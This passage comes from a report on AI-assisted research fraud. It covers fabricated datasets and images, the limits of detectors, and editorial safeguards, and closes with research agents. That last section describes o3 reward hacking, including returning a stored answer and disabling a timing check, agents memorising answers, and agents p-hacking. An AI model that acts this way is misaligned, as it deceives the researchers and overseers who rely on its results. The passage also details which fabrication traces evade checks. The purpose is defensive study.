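In 2023 the eye surgeon Giuseppe Giannaccare and his colleagues had GPT-4 create a dataset in which one eye operation worked better than another. A real trial with 77 participants had found similar results for the two. At *Nature*'s request, the biostatisticians Jack Wilkinson and Zewen Lu examined the fake data and found that many patients' names didn't match their sex, measurements before and after surgery were uncorrelated, and too many ages ended in 7 or 8. They found these problems only after a thorough examination, according to the Brazilian magazine Pesquisa FAPESP.

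In a 2025 follow-up, Taloni, Coco, Giannaccare and others tested whether a model could avoid such mistakes. They had GPT-4o invent 12 datasets for three fictional eye studies and ran 304 tests on them. They found 103 signs of fabrication, including first visits at weekends, wrongly calculated ages and repetitive last digits. They then built a custom version of the chatbot with detailed instructions for avoiding these signs and generated 12 more datasets. This time, 14 of the 304 tests found a problem, and four datasets passed as authentic. If every test had used the usual 5% threshold, genuine data would have failed about 15 by chance.

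One of the co-authors argues in *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn't recognized by forensic experts?* that making a credible dataset is much harder than the 2023 news coverage implied. That seems right for a casual user, since the improved datasets relied on instructions that drew on a forensic team's knowledge. But a paper mill needs to write such instructions only once.

Newer models still get relationships wrong when nobody supplies them. Momosaki, Ushida and colleagues (2026), in *Exploratory Evaluation of the Statistical Fidelity*, took 1,000 real hip fracture patients and gave three models summary statistics for each variable, such as its mean and standard deviation. They asked each model for 1,000 imaginary patients with clinically plausible relationships. Gemini 3.8 Flash reproduced the means almost perfectly, but all three models distorted some of the correlations:

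| Correlation between | Real patients | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of rehabilitation and length of stay | 0.729 | 0.407 | 0.016 | 0.837 |
| Days until rehabilitation and days until surgery | 0.295 | 0.705 | 0.775 | 0.422 |
| Barthel Index at admission and at discharge | 0.357 | 0.257 | 0.600 | 0.581 |

Across the 36 pairs of variables, the average error in the correlation was about 0.1 for each model. In a study of 1,000 patients, chance moves a correlation by about 0.03, so someone who knows the usual values would notice many of these errors. In a study of 50 patients, chance moves it by about 0.14, which would hide an error of 0.1.

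Momosaki and colleagues wanted practice data for researchers, not convincing fakes, and ran each model only once. A fabricator could run a model repeatedly, give it the correct correlations from a published paper, or start from real public records and change only the outcome. In *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing*, the journal editors Zimmer and Bousquet (2026) warn that AI trained on open data can produce data that meet the expected statistical standards but don't correspond to any experiment.

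Invented measurements can also agree with each other too closely. Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, compared real measurements from a short-circuited electrical circuit with data from a script written by a language model. In the real data, resistance typically differed from voltage divided by current by about 0.006 ohms, because each measurement has its own error. In the script's data the difference was about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ ohms, which is computer rounding error. Kimuya and colleagues conclude that language models can't produce valid data for truly new experiments. One circuit is weak evidence for such a broad claim, and a fabricator could remove this sign with one line of code that adds noise to each measurement.

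### Tables of invented results

GRIM and baseline tests don't help with most computer science papers, which report tables of benchmark scores instead of averages over a few people. Huang, Peng and Qu (2026), in *TAB-AUDIT*, therefore looked for other signs of invention. They collected 1,012 recent human-written papers on language processing and had GPT-4o write 976 papers with invented results, based on the abstracts of real papers. The two sets contained 5,284 tables in total.

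The method works as follows:

1. A language model processes two versions of each table, one with the numbers masked and one with only the digits.
2. For each version, it calculates the perplexity, which measures how poorly the model predicts the text. If it gives every digit that appears a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10.
3. The difference between the two perplexities is the main signal. Fabricated tables tended to have conventional headings but numbers that were unusual for such a table.
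4. The method adds simpler features, such as the table's shape, repeated values and decimal places. Fabricated tables were too tidy, with more repeated values, more steadily rising columns and fewer decimals.
5. A classifier combines the median of each feature across a paper's tables into one score.

Huang and colleagues set the threshold to flag about 5% of human papers. They tested the classifier on papers from GPT-4o and on 197 papers from GPT-5.2, a model not used in training the classifier. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen fabricated paper gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen human one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The last row of the table is the positive predictive value, calculated by assuming that 2% of papers are fabricated.

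| | GPT-4o papers | GPT-5.2 papers |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.987 | 0.883 |
| Fabricated papers caught | 93.3% | 21.8% |
| Human papers wrongly flagged | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| Share of flags that would be right | 26% | 8% |

Even with an AUROC of 0.883, a journal that can tolerate few false alarms would miss almost four in five of the GPT-5.2 papers. The results above used an old model, GPT-2, to calculate perplexity. A simpler version of the test with a newer model, Qwen, caught 3.0% of the GPT-5.2 papers and flagged 5.5% of the human ones, which is worse than choosing papers at random.

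Three doctoral students who judged 50 tables did little better, with an AUROC of 0.66. The fabricated papers were also a fairly easy test, because the models wrote the numbers directly as text. The tests did not include a fabricator who uses a program to simulate the scores, which might remove much of the mismatch. Huang and colleagues recommend the method only for choosing which papers people should read.

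### Images with and without an original

Until recently, most image checks looked for duplicates. Elisabeth Bik and her colleagues examined over 20,000 biomedical papers by eye and found inappropriately duplicated images in about 4%, and at least half of those cases suggested deliberate manipulation, according to Mo and colleagues. Programs such as ImageTwin and Proofig now compare figures across millions of papers and can find flipped or rotated copies. A match is convincing because anyone can compare the two images side by side.

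This method depends on images being reused, as did the image-sharing network that Richardson and colleagues built. A newly generated image has no original to match, so an editor has nothing to compare it with, and software has to judge from the image alone whether it looks generated.

People seem unable to tell real images from altered ones for some common types of image. In *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes*, Luo, Tang and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT Images 2.0 alter 52 published images so that each appeared to show a different result. Some were photographs of tumours and the others were western blots, in which dark bands show how much of a protein a sample contains. Then 24 researchers with doctorates and experience as peer reviewers judged the real and altered images. Their average accuracy was 50.5%, about the same as guessing. They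 caught 38.5% of the altered images and wrongly suspected 38.5% of the real ones.

The best of three commercial detectors had an AUROC of 0.790, and the worst had 0.485. These figures apply only to successful forgeries, because the team tried five to ten prompts per image and discarded the failures, as a forger would. However, the forgeries started from published images and kept much of their appearance, so duplicate-detection software might have matched some of them to the originals. The team didn't test this, and a forger could avoid a match by starting from an unpublished photograph.

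False alarms are a problem even with older fakes. Gosselin (2025), in *AI detectors are poor western blot classifiers*, tested three free detectors on 48 blots made with ChatGPT in May 2024 and 48 genuine ones from 2015. The best detector, Is It AI?, flagged 96% of the fakes but also 46% of the genuine blots. If 10% of blots were generated, only 19% of its flags would be right, and at 2% only about 4% would be. Cropping the images from four columns of bands to two reduced the share of fakes it flagged to 58%. Its AUROC was 0.90 on Gosselin's images and 0.733 on the forgeries that Luo and colleagues made in 2026. The two sets differ in other ways, but the drop is consistent with generators improving faster than detectors.

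Detectors built for photographs of faces and scenes do even worse on scientific figures in general. *SciFigDetect* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine of them on 72,965 real figures and 150,807 generated ones. The detectors labeled nearly everything real, and none detected more than about 15% of the generated figures. The paper reports an average accuracy of 53.68% for the best detector, but its averages for most of the others count generated figures twice. If real and generated figures count equally for all nine, the averages range from 48% to 54%.

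Training a detector on scientific figures helps, but only for the generator used in training. One detector trained on figures by Google's Nano Banana classified 97.6% of that generator's images correctly, but only 28.4% of GPT's. TAB-AUDIT has the same weakness with tables. Even a perfect detector of AI-generated images would miss many fabricated figures, because a bar chart that ordinary software draws from invented numbers is not AI-generated.

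### Gene sequences and other outside facts

Some claims in a paper can be checked against facts that the author doesn't control. Gene studies use short sequences of DNA or RNA letters that should each bind to one gene, and papers list these sequences so that others can repeat the experiment. Nobody can tell by eye whether a sequence matches its gene, but a program called Seek & Blastn extracts the sequences and their stated targets from a paper and compares them with genetic databases. Researchers used it to screen more than 11,700 papers and found 712 with wrong sequences.

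Pathmendra, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of nucleotide sequence reagent identities in original publications*, checked by hand 6,647 sequences from papers in the prestigious journal *Molecular Cancer*. They found that 251 (3.8%) were wrong, and these appeared in 91 of 334 papers. They also checked 42 *Oncogene* papers on two kinds of RNA and found errors in 21.

A wrong sequence usually means that the experiment, as described, would have measured a different gene or none at all. A mill that swaps gene names in a template would be expected to make such errors, since nobody uses the sequence and discovers that it fails. But honest researchers also make copying errors, design sequences from faulty database entries, or take wrong ones from earlier papers, and studies that list more sequences have more chances to include a mistake. An error is therefore a good reason to ask the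 authors what they used, but it does not prove that they never ran the experiment.

The same approach works with ordinary facts. The GPT-4o datasets included weekend clinic visits. In the hip fracture data, 24 of Claude's 1,000 invented patients received more rehabilitation than Japan's health insurance would pay for, even at the higher limit of nine units a day for certain patients.

It is unclear whether AI makes wrong gene sequences rarer. The papers that Pathmendra and colleagues checked date from 2014 to 2020, before chatbots, and there seems to be no comparable count for recent papers. A model that writes a sequence from memory may well invent it, as older chatbots did with references, but one that can search a genetic database can copy the correct sequence and check it before submission. If mills use models that can search, wrong sequences will probably become rarer in fabricated papers,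 and a correct sequence will be little evidence that anyone did the experiment.

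## Which signals survive cheap and varied fabrication

A flag keeps working only if avoiding it is expensive. Suppose a mill earns *V* dollars from each accepted paper, and a flag stops a share *q* of the papers that show the usual traces of fabrication. Leaving the traces in costs the mill *qV* per paper on average. If the mill can remove them for less than that, it will, and the flag stops working. Even a flag that stops nearly every paper with traces lasts only while removing them costs more than about *V* per paper.

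The advertised prices give a rough idea of *V*. The median advertised price was 788 dollars for first place and 420 for fifth, so if prices fall evenly in between, five places bring in about 3,020 dollars. A flag that stops 80% of papers with traces then costs the mill about 2,400 dollars per paper. When Maupin and colleagues tested a chatbot on health-survey papers, producing one that passed a plagiarism check took about two hours, which would cost 40 dollars at 20 dollars an hour.

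Cheap production also helps mills stay profitable despite flags they can't avoid. If a paper costs 1,000 dollars to make, a flag that stops more than 67% of the mill's papers makes the mill unprofitable. If a paper costs 40 dollars, the flag has to stop almost 99%. Publication fees and the work of submitting would lower both percentages, but a mill can now lose most of its papers and still make money.

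Generative AI has made text, routine analysis, figures and citing papers much cheaper to produce. It has had much less effect on the cost of recruiting a real person to sign a paper, securing an editor's cooperation, or obtaining a tissue sample or permission to use restricted data. Signals that depend on these should stay useful for longer. But paper mills can pay signatories and editors, and AI can invent raw data, so each signal has to be examined separately.

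### What fake product reviews teach

Online shops have a similar problem. Sellers pay for good reviews, and the fake accounts that write them also review ordinary products to look like normal customers, which researchers call camouflage. Hooi, Song and colleagues (2016) presented an algorithm in *FRAUDAR* that camouflage doesn't weaken, and proved a limit on how much fraud can escape it.

The algorithm uses a network that links each account to the products it reviewed. Fake accounts have to review the products of paying customers, so together they form an unusually dense group. The search works as follows:

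1. Give each review a weight of 1/log(*d* + 5), where *d* is the number of reviews its product has. A review counts 0.43 if the product has 5 reviews and 0.14 if it has 995, because honest products can be very popular.
2. Score a group by adding up the weights of the reviews inside it and dividing by the number of accounts and products in the group.
3. Start with the whole network, remove the account or product that contributes the least weight, and repeat until nothing is left.
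4. Return the highest-scoring group found along the way.

Fake accounts camouflage themselves by also reviewing products outside the fraudulent group. This can't lower the weight of the fake reviews, because that weight depends only on how many reviews the products whose sellers paid for them have. If it depended on how many reviews an account had written, fake accounts could lower their score by reviewing hundreds of other products.

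The limit follows from a property of the search, which always returns a group with at least half the highest score in the network. If the returned group scores *g*, no group scores more than 2*g*. Hooi and colleagues also assume that at least a share *λ* of each paying product's reviews are fake, since buying only a few would hardly help. With *m* fake accounts, a product has at most *m* fake reviews and *m*/*λ* reviews in total, so each fake review has a weight of at least 1/log(*m*/*λ* + 5). With *n* paying products, the number of fake reviews is therefore at most

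2(*m* + *n*) × *g* × log(*m*/*λ* + 5)

Suppose *g* and *λ* are both 0.5 and there are 100 paying products:

| Fake accounts | Fake reviews that could hide | Per product |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 698 | 7 |
| 500 | 4,148 | 41 |
| 5,000 | 46,975 | 470 |

The limit grows roughly in proportion to the number of fake accounts, so it restrains fraud only if accounts are scarce. Liu, Hooi and Faloutsos (2017), in *Fraud Detection using Graph Topology and Temporal Spikes*, note that fraudsters buy large pools of accounts to make their attacks less obvious. They also note that searching for dense groups tends to catch too many honest accounts.

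The search did find real fraud on Twitter. In 2009 data with 1.47 billion follower links, it returned a group of 4,031 followers and 4,313 accounts they followed, with 68% of all possible links between them present. Hooi and colleagues checked 125 accounts from each side by hand and classed 57% of the followers and 40% of the followed accounts as fraudulent, deleted or suspended, compared with 25% of undetected accounts with similar numbers of followers.

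How well this carries over to science depends on what corresponds to the accounts. For bought citations, the accounts are the citing papers, which a chatbot can write for almost no money, so the limit soon becomes too high to matter. For colluding reviewers or editors, the accounts are people. If journals verify their identities, a mill has to recruit another person each time it wants to spread its activity more thinly, so the limit does constrain it.

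Density is a poor guide to sold authorship. A physics collaboration whose 1,000 members all sign 80 papers would score about 11 if papers replaced products in the calculation. A mill that sells one place each to 1,000 people, spread across 200 papers, would score about 0.4. Investigators would have to remove large collaborations first, and even then the mill's customers would hardly stand out. They are easier to find by looking for co-authors who have no other links to each other.

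### Real names and willing editors

According to STM, over 7,000 journals now collect ORCID identifiers, which are permanent numbers for individual researchers, and some publishers also require an institutional email address and a link to an institutional profile. Anyone can register for an ORCID, so the number mainly helps distinguish people with the same name. An institutional address is better evidence of identity because the institution has to issue it.

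These checks work against people who don't exist or aren't who they claim to be, such as reviewers with made-up addresses or the impostors who became guest editors at Hindawi. Suppose a mill needs 3,000 favourable reviews a year, and a reviewer attracts attention after ten reviews. The checks mean the mill has to find 300 real people willing to lend their names, instead of setting up 300 free email addresses. There seems to be no published measure of how many fakes the checks stop, and they do nothing about the mill's customers, who are real doctors at real hospitals.

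Bribing editors is expensive if the offer Sabel received is typical. At 1,000 dollars per point of impact factor, one acceptance in a journal with an impact factor of 3 would cost 3,000 dollars, nearly all the mill's income from the five author places. A mill would have to charge more for such journals, pay editors less, or stick to journals with low impact factors. AI doesn't lower the price of a bribe, but a mill that saves 960 dollars on writing a paper can offer that money to an editor.

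Proof that someone contributed to a paper is also easier to produce now. When authors ask to add a name after submission, the usual safeguard is a form signed by everyone on the paper. Ursić and colleagues point out that all of them have a reason to sign, especially if the newcomer will help pay the publication fee. An editor can ask for analysis code, dated emails or earlier drafts, but authors could forge these, and AI tools can completely reanalyse a public dataset. The *Journal of Global Health* therefore prints every such change and the reason for it in the paper, so that people who know the authors can judge whether it is plausible.

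### Asking for raw data

As editor-in-chief of *Molecular Brain*, Miyakawa handled 180 manuscripts between 2017 and September 2019 (*No raw data, no science*, 2020). He asked for the raw data behind 41 of them before sending them to reviewers, because the results looked "too beautiful to be true". Typically, the error bars were very short despite few samples, or the effect was huge.

Authors withdrew 21 manuscripts. Miyakawa rejected 19 of the other 20 because the data were insufficient. Nine were missing some or all of the data, and in seven the data didn't match the results. Only one manuscript went out for review, and the journal accepted it.

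The 40 manuscripts may not all have been fabricated. Some authors may not have wanted to gather their files, or may have preferred a journal that asked for less. Miyakawa had also asked for exact p-values and corrections for multiple testing. The larger problem is that he didn't request raw data for the other 139 manuscripts, so nobody knows how many honest laboratories would also have failed to provide it. If 20% of the suspicious manuscripts were fabricated, and all the fabricators and half of the honest authors failed, a failure would raise the probability of fabrication only from 20% to 33%.

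Authors can ignore a request for data more easily after publication, when they no longer need the editor's approval. Fourteen of the 40 manuscripts later appeared in other journals, 12 of them in journals that require or recommend sharing data on request. Miyakawa requested the data behind those 12 papers. Ten research groups didn't reply, one refused, and one sent a single sample per condition when there should have been six. This is a good reason to require data before publication, as *Molecular Brain* decided to do from March 2020.

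The manuscripts Miyakawa checked predate chatbots. A fabricator could now invent the measurements first and calculate the figures from them, which would avoid the mismatches he found in seven cases. Photographs of whole western blots are harder to invent consistently, but reviewers could not tell altered blots from real ones in the test by Luo and colleagues. Requests for raw data will probably still catch people who haven't invented any. But they add only a few hours of work per paper for a paper mill, so they are much less useful against mills than they were in 2019.

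Records that somebody else keeps are harder to invent. An editor can ask for the supplier's invoice for the mice, the ethics committee's approval, or a stored sample. Chris Graf, research integrity director at Springer Nature, told Times Higher Education that publishers are working with the makers of machines that produce western blots to help verify results. A machine could, for example, digitally sign each image, so a generated image would lack a valid signature. The signature wouldn't show which samples were in the gel, so a mill could run one real gel and label it as any protein. But the mill would still need a laboratory, and materials for every new image.

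### Data that need permission

When researchers have to apply for a dataset, its owner knows who has it. An editor could ask the owner whether any of a paper's authors had access, and another approved team could rerun the analysis. A paper mill inventing results from such a dataset would need an accomplice with access, and would risk someone finding that the results don't match the data.

This makes restricted data a good defence against fabrication, but not against formulaic papers. The number of these surged even for datasets that require permission, such as UK Biobank. Someone with access doesn't need to invent results, because a real analysis takes an afternoon. Data owners could also approve each study separately, as Spick and colleagues recommend, but this only helps if somebody reads the applications, and AI can write those too.

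### Comparing submissions between publishers

A single publisher can't see that a manuscript has also been submitted to three others, so many publishers share the STM Integrity Hub, which screens submissions across its members for signs of paper mills. In September 2025 it screened 125,000 papers a month for more than 35 publishers with 15 tools, and intercepted about 1,000 of them (STM, 2025). By June 2026 it screened 200,000 a month for more than 50 publishers with 20 tools, and still intercepted about 1,000 (STM, 2026).

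If both figures are right, the share intercepted fell from 0.8% to 0.5%. Mills may have become better at avoiding the tools, or the publishers that joined later may receive fewer mill papers. Another likely explanation is that STM has not updated the 1,000, since the 2026 sheet still gives September 2025 as the date of its data. If 2% of submissions come from mills, the system stopped about 40% of them in 2025, assuming that every intercepted paper was from a mill. Publishers have not released the share of intercepted papers that turned out to be genuine.

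Catching simultaneous submissions should slow paper mills down, and AI can't easily make up the delay. Suppose each journal takes three months to decide and accepts one in five of a mill's manuscripts. A mill that sends a manuscript to one journal at a time waits 15 months on average for an acceptance. Sending it to five at once gives a 67% chance of an acceptance within three months.

Submitting the same paper to several journals at once helps a mill mainly when papers are expensive to make. With a chatbot, a mill can write five different papers and send one to each journal. It can also submit one study in five wordings under placeholder names, then add its customers as authors after acceptance. In either case, comparing text between publishers will find little. Comparing people still helps, because the same customers, reviewers and correspondence addresses may appear at several publishers.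 Mills can also avoid the system publishers use to compare submissions, since only a small share of the world's thousands of publishers belong to it.

### Limits on submissions

If a high output rate no longer indicates that something is wrong, a journal or conference can limit it instead of trying to interpret it. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, allows each person to be an author of at most five submissions to its 2027 conference, according to its *Explaining the New Policies*. Authors must give their names and provide a video in which one of them explains the work, and the organisers publish every submission. Authors and reviewers may use AI. The organisers complain that people can now solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the solution.

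Submissions rose despite the limit. STOC received about 800 in each of the two previous years, and the organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or many more without new rules. The public list on STOC's website has 1,665. Submissions to two related conferences, SODA and ITCS, rose by 50% and 66% in a year. Submissions to ICLR, a large machine learning conference, tripled from 20,000 to 60,000, although it too had introduced limits.

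Per-author limits do little to slow growth that comes from many people submitting one or two papers each. ICLR allows 20 papers per author, a number that fewer than 0.2% of authors had exceeded the year before. The organisers say that even 20 is unreasonable, but that they chose it to protect junior researchers, who can't always control which papers their supervisor signs.

arXiv's limit of two submissions a month is much stricter. It covers every field, and a rejected paper uses up part of the allowance, as 闻乐 (2026) reports. Boboris calls it a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools. September's submissions generated almost 9,000 support requests, roughly one for every four or five papers. But the limit applies only to the person who submits the paper, so co-authors can take turns, as the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) points out. Five co-authors could post ten papers a month,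 or 120 a year, which is well above the threshold of 72 that Ioannidis and colleagues used for hyperprolific authors.

These limits don't affect a paper mill whose customers each want one paper. They mostly restrict individuals, including honest ones, who use AI to write many papers. They can be a sensible way to share out reviewers' time, but they don't help find fabrication.

STOC's video requirement tests something that someone who buys a paper doesn't get with it. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require a talk of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author is visible, and forbid an AI-generated presenter. Reviewers can reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. They don't have to watch the videos, but watching all 1,665 would take about 700 hours, or about seven hours for each of the 99 committee members.

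Someone who bought a proof would have to learn it to record an explanation of it, unless a chatbot wrote the script. A short live interview would be a better test because the person would have to answer questions. In experimental fields, neither a recording nor an interview would prove much, since someone who made up an experiment can describe it fluently.

### The cost to newcomers

Checks that require something scarce, such as an institutional email address or data storage, also burden honest researchers who lack it. About 15% of corresponding authors in PubMed use a private email address. If 2% of papers were fake and a publisher refused all private addresses, it would turn away at least 130 honest papers out of every 1,000, even if every fake had a private address. Independent researchers and doctors at small hospitals would be the most affected. Data requirements have a similar effect.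 Miyakawa acknowledges that large files are expensive to deposit and that institutions differ in the storage and skills they can offer.

For its 2027 conference, ICLR will let an author submit only one paper that has no author qualified to review for the conference. About 20% of submissions in 2026 were of this kind. The organisers rejected a quarter of them without review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of other papers, but some were excellent. The organisers admit that the limit will hurt researchers established in other fields and junior researchers with several good papers waiting. It also gives a qualified reviewer's name a market value, since adding one removes the limit, and the organisers are watching for people who trade authorship.

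Wang and colleagues reviewed 230 publications and institutional records. They conclude that safeguards tend to move work and risk from one group to another, and that there is little direct evidence so far on how authors adapt to new rules. Editors could reduce the burden by asking for proof that is hard to produce only after a simple check flags a paper. The flag in the first worked example marks 65 papers in 1,000, so the editor would ask 49 honest authors for raw data instead of 980. Checking 5% of the remaining papers at random would add about 47 requests. A mill can't avoid a random check by removing traces, although losing one paper in 20 wouldn't put it out of business.

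| Signal | What it relies on | What AI does to it | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author's output rate | Honest research takes time | Raises honest output | Sudden jumps, and high rates in slow laboratory or clinical work |
| Surge from one dataset | Producers crowd into a few datasets | Makes it easy to use many | Warnings about datasets where one easy analysis can be repeated |
| Shared wording | Rewording takes effort | Makes rewording nearly free | Older papers and careless copying |
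| Invented references | Nobody looks the reference up | Caused the problem; newer tools can check references | Careless authors |
| Concentrated citations | Citing papers cost money | Spreads citations over many papers | Citations in selective databases |
| Co-authors with no shared history | Customers are real people with their own records | Little | Bulk buyers and reused names; misses single buyers |
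| Editors' records | Fakes are eventually found | Makes fakes harder to find | Editors who keep handling each other's manuscripts |
| Impossible statistics | People invent averages without data | Calculates them from invented records | Honest mistakes and careless fabrication |
| Duplicated images | Mills reuse pictures | Generates new ones | Older papers and cheap mills |
| Raw data | Inventing data is harder than drawing a graph | Invents matching data | Samples and records that other people hold |
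| Restricted datasets | The owner knows who has access | Little for access; speeds up analysis | Checks on invented results, but not on formulaic papers |
| Submissions across publishers | Mills send one paper to several journals | Writes a different paper for each | Repeated customers, reviewers and addresses |
| Explaining the work | Customers don't understand what they bought | Helps them rehearse | Live questions, mainly in theoretical fields |

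## How automated research agents produce false results

When a paper mill uses a chatbot to write, a person still decides what each paper will claim. A research agent is an AI system that plans, runs and writes up research steps with little human direction, so it may choose the claim itself. An honest scientist who uses one can publish a false result without knowing it.

### From question to paper

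One of the best-documented research agents is The AI Scientist, which the company Sakana AI developed with university researchers. It works on machine learning, where most experiments run entirely on a computer. The first version, described in *The AI Scientist* (2024), cost about 15 dollars per paper, roughly a fiftieth of the median price that mills ask for first authorship. In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) explain how a later version works:

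1. A language model proposes ideas, each with a title, a reason for pursuing it and a plan for experiments. It searches a database of papers and discards ideas that are too close to published work.
2. The system writes code and runs the experiments. In its more independent mode, it tries many variants of the code, first to get something working, then to tune the settings, carry out the plan, and test which parts of the method matter. It carries the best-performing version from each stage into the next.
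3. It fills in a conference template section by section from its notes and plots, then searches for papers to cite over 20 rounds.
4. A separate program writes five reviews of the paper and combines them into a decision to accept or reject.

Choosing the best-scoring version can inflate results even if all the code is correct. The best of ten equally good versions will score about 1.5 standard deviations above their average by luck alone, so a paper that reports that score without a fresh test will overstate how good the method is.

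The built-in reviewer is also lenient. On papers from 2025, it recommended accepting 52% of those the conference had rejected, compared with 17% for human reviewers in an earlier experiment. Overall, it matched conference decisions about as well as human reviewers do, with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on accepted and on rejected papers) of 66%.

The team submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, with the organisers' permission. Reviewers knew that some submissions came from an AI but not which ones. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as planned. According to *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025), the withdrawn paper tested a method for helping a model generalise and mainly reported how difficult this was. The workshop was about ideas that hadn't worked, so there was little pressure to make the result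 look better.

This was the first time a fully AI-generated paper had passed peer review, but the workshop accepted about 70% of submissions. People had picked the most promising outputs at each stage, although they didn't edit them. The team judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference. Common faults included code that didn't implement the main idea correctly, mistakes in the experiments, and inaccurate citations.

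Newer agents can do more. *AppliedScientist* (2026) revises an existing paper through five rounds of AI review and new experiments. This takes about nine hours on one graphics processor and costs about 65 dollars. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) includes separate agents that audit the research. In the two projects described in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), the agents handled all the programming, but a leading conference would have rejected both papers without review for exceeding the page limit.

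*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest recent test. Ten scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to existing papers and listed the requirements that a good follow-up must meet. Nine agents each wrote a paper on every proposal, with no time limit and up to five chances to improve it. None of the 135 papers met every requirement. The best agent, GPT-6-Astra, met 84% of the requirements for completeness and scientific quality, and the weakest met 44%.

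### Five kinds of false result

An agent's result can be false in at least five ways:

| Kind | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | The agent attempts the task and gets it wrong | An agent leaves four planned experiments off its schedule, then checks the results against that same schedule and finds 41 of 41 complete |
| Invention | The agent reports data or runs that don't exist | A program prints numbers that the agent typed in, and the paper presents them as computed |
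| Selective analysis | The agent runs many real analyses and reports the one that gives the wanted answer | A paper reports the one significant outcome out of 18 |
| Reward hacking | The agent gets a high score by exploiting how the task is scored | A program finds the stored correct answer and returns it |
| Misreporting | The work is real but the paper describes it wrongly | A paper claims 400 rounds of training and the logs show 320 |

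Someone with the agent's files can usually tell these kinds of false result apart. If a number appears nowhere in the files, the agent may have invented it. If the number belongs to a different experiment from the one the paper names, the agent misreported it. Selective analysis shows up as a long series of discarded analyses, and reward hacking as code that satisfies the scorer without doing the task. "Honest error", a loose term when applied to a program, means here that nothing in the files suggests the agent was aiming at anything but the task.

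Paper mills also invent results, as when they make up a trial, and analyze data selectively, as when they test one vitamin after another in NHANES. Reward hacking is closer to what a mill's customers do when they get the Scopus entry they need without doing the research. Honest errors and misreporting are more like the faults of a careless laboratory.

An agent differs from a paper mill mainly in having no buyer. A mill invents results because someone pays for them, and its fakes only have to get past editors and reviewers. An agent gains nothing from publication. The pressure on it comes from its instructions and from training that rewarded high scores and finished tasks. The first person it misleads is often the researcher using it. A mill can also use an agent, in which case the mill's motives apply.

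Intent is also much harder to establish for agents than for paper mills, whose advertisements and prices show that they sell papers deliberately. The evaluation organisation METR asked OpenAI's o3 ten times whether a plan the model had just produced for cheating on a task followed the user's intention, and o3 answered no every time. On some other tasks, it consistently answered yes. Even the "no" answers don't prove intent to deceive, because o3 may have treated the test as a game in which unconventional solutions are allowed.

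### Reward hacking by task and by instruction

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) gives the best-known rates of reward hacking, for an early version of o3. The model hacked the scoring in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a large set of mostly software tasks, and in at least 30% of runs on RE-Bench, a small set of AI research problems. On one RE-Bench problem, it did so in every run.

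METR thinks the most likely explanation is that the model could read the whole scoring program in RE-Bench, which made the program easier to exploit and may have given the model the idea of exploiting it. One task asked for a fast program to do a particular calculation. The scorer had already computed the correct answer for comparison, so o3 wrote a program that found this answer in memory and returned it. It also disabled the step the scorer needed to time the program properly. RE-Bench problems may also be harder, which would make honest solutions less attractive.

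Telling o3 not to cheat hardly helped. METR ran several wordings of one task 20 times each and counted how often o3's first response contained a plan to hack the scoring. According to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), the rate was 80% (16 runs) with the original wording and 95% (19 runs) when the prompt asked for only the methods that the task's designer probably intended. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about a third of the time, so the request probably didn't make matters worse. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still planned to hack in 14 of 20 runs.

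METR's figures are probably too low, because it counted only the hacks it found. On RE-Bench, its staff looked for suspiciously high scores, then read every run in the three groups of tasks where they had found hacking. On HCAST, where no score can be suspiciously high, they had another model flag suspicious runs and reviewed those. When they tried both approaches on runs by an older Claude model, they found five hacks, of which only two were caught by both. If the approaches missed hacks independently, both missed about one more. But both would probably miss a subtle hack, so the true number could be higher. The 43-fold difference may also be partly because METR read the RE-Bench runs more closely.

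*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) reports a test in which two agents each wrote three programs for a task using Quran recitation data. The average error was 0.007 for Codex, running GPT-5.5, and 0.078 for Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8. But Codex's three programs contained 39, 19 and 41 six-digit numbers that could be memorised answers, while Claude Code's contained none. The count includes some legitimate constants, so it overstates the memorising. Even so, Codex's lower error is weak evidence that its programs would work on new recordings. Three runs per agent are also too few to estimate how often either model memorises answers.

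Blatant cheating was rare in the test by Lee and colleagues. The judge, another AI model, found that 2 of the 135 papers presented typed-in results as computed and that 23 had used test data during development. About half of the research directions had no single score to maximise, so the agents had less to exploit than in RE-Bench.

### Asking an agent for a significant result

In science, a p-value below 0.05 often counts as success. Trying different analyses until one falls below that level is called p-hacking. In *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?* (2026), Asher, Malzahn and colleagues at Stanford ran 640 sessions in which two agents reanalysed four published studies that had found no effect. Both agents refused an explicit request to produce significant results.

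A vaguer request works much better. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, simulated a trial of an employment programme with 2,000 participants. The programme had no effect on any of nine outcomes, each measured after six and twelve months. They asked agents for a "compelling, defensible finding to motivate its next study", encouraged them to explore the data, and told them to discuss the fact that the finding was exploratory. They also tested one agent on data from three real experiments after shuffling the treatment or making one up, so there was again no effect to find.

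Someone who tests *k* independent outcomes with no real effects will find at least one significant result with probability 1 − 0.95*ᵏ*. For the 18 outcomes in the simulated trial, this is 60%. The last column of the table gives the number of independent tests that would produce each agent's rate by chance:

| Data | Agent | Significant results | Equivalent number of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated trial | Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 15 |
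| Simulated trial | GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% | 41 |
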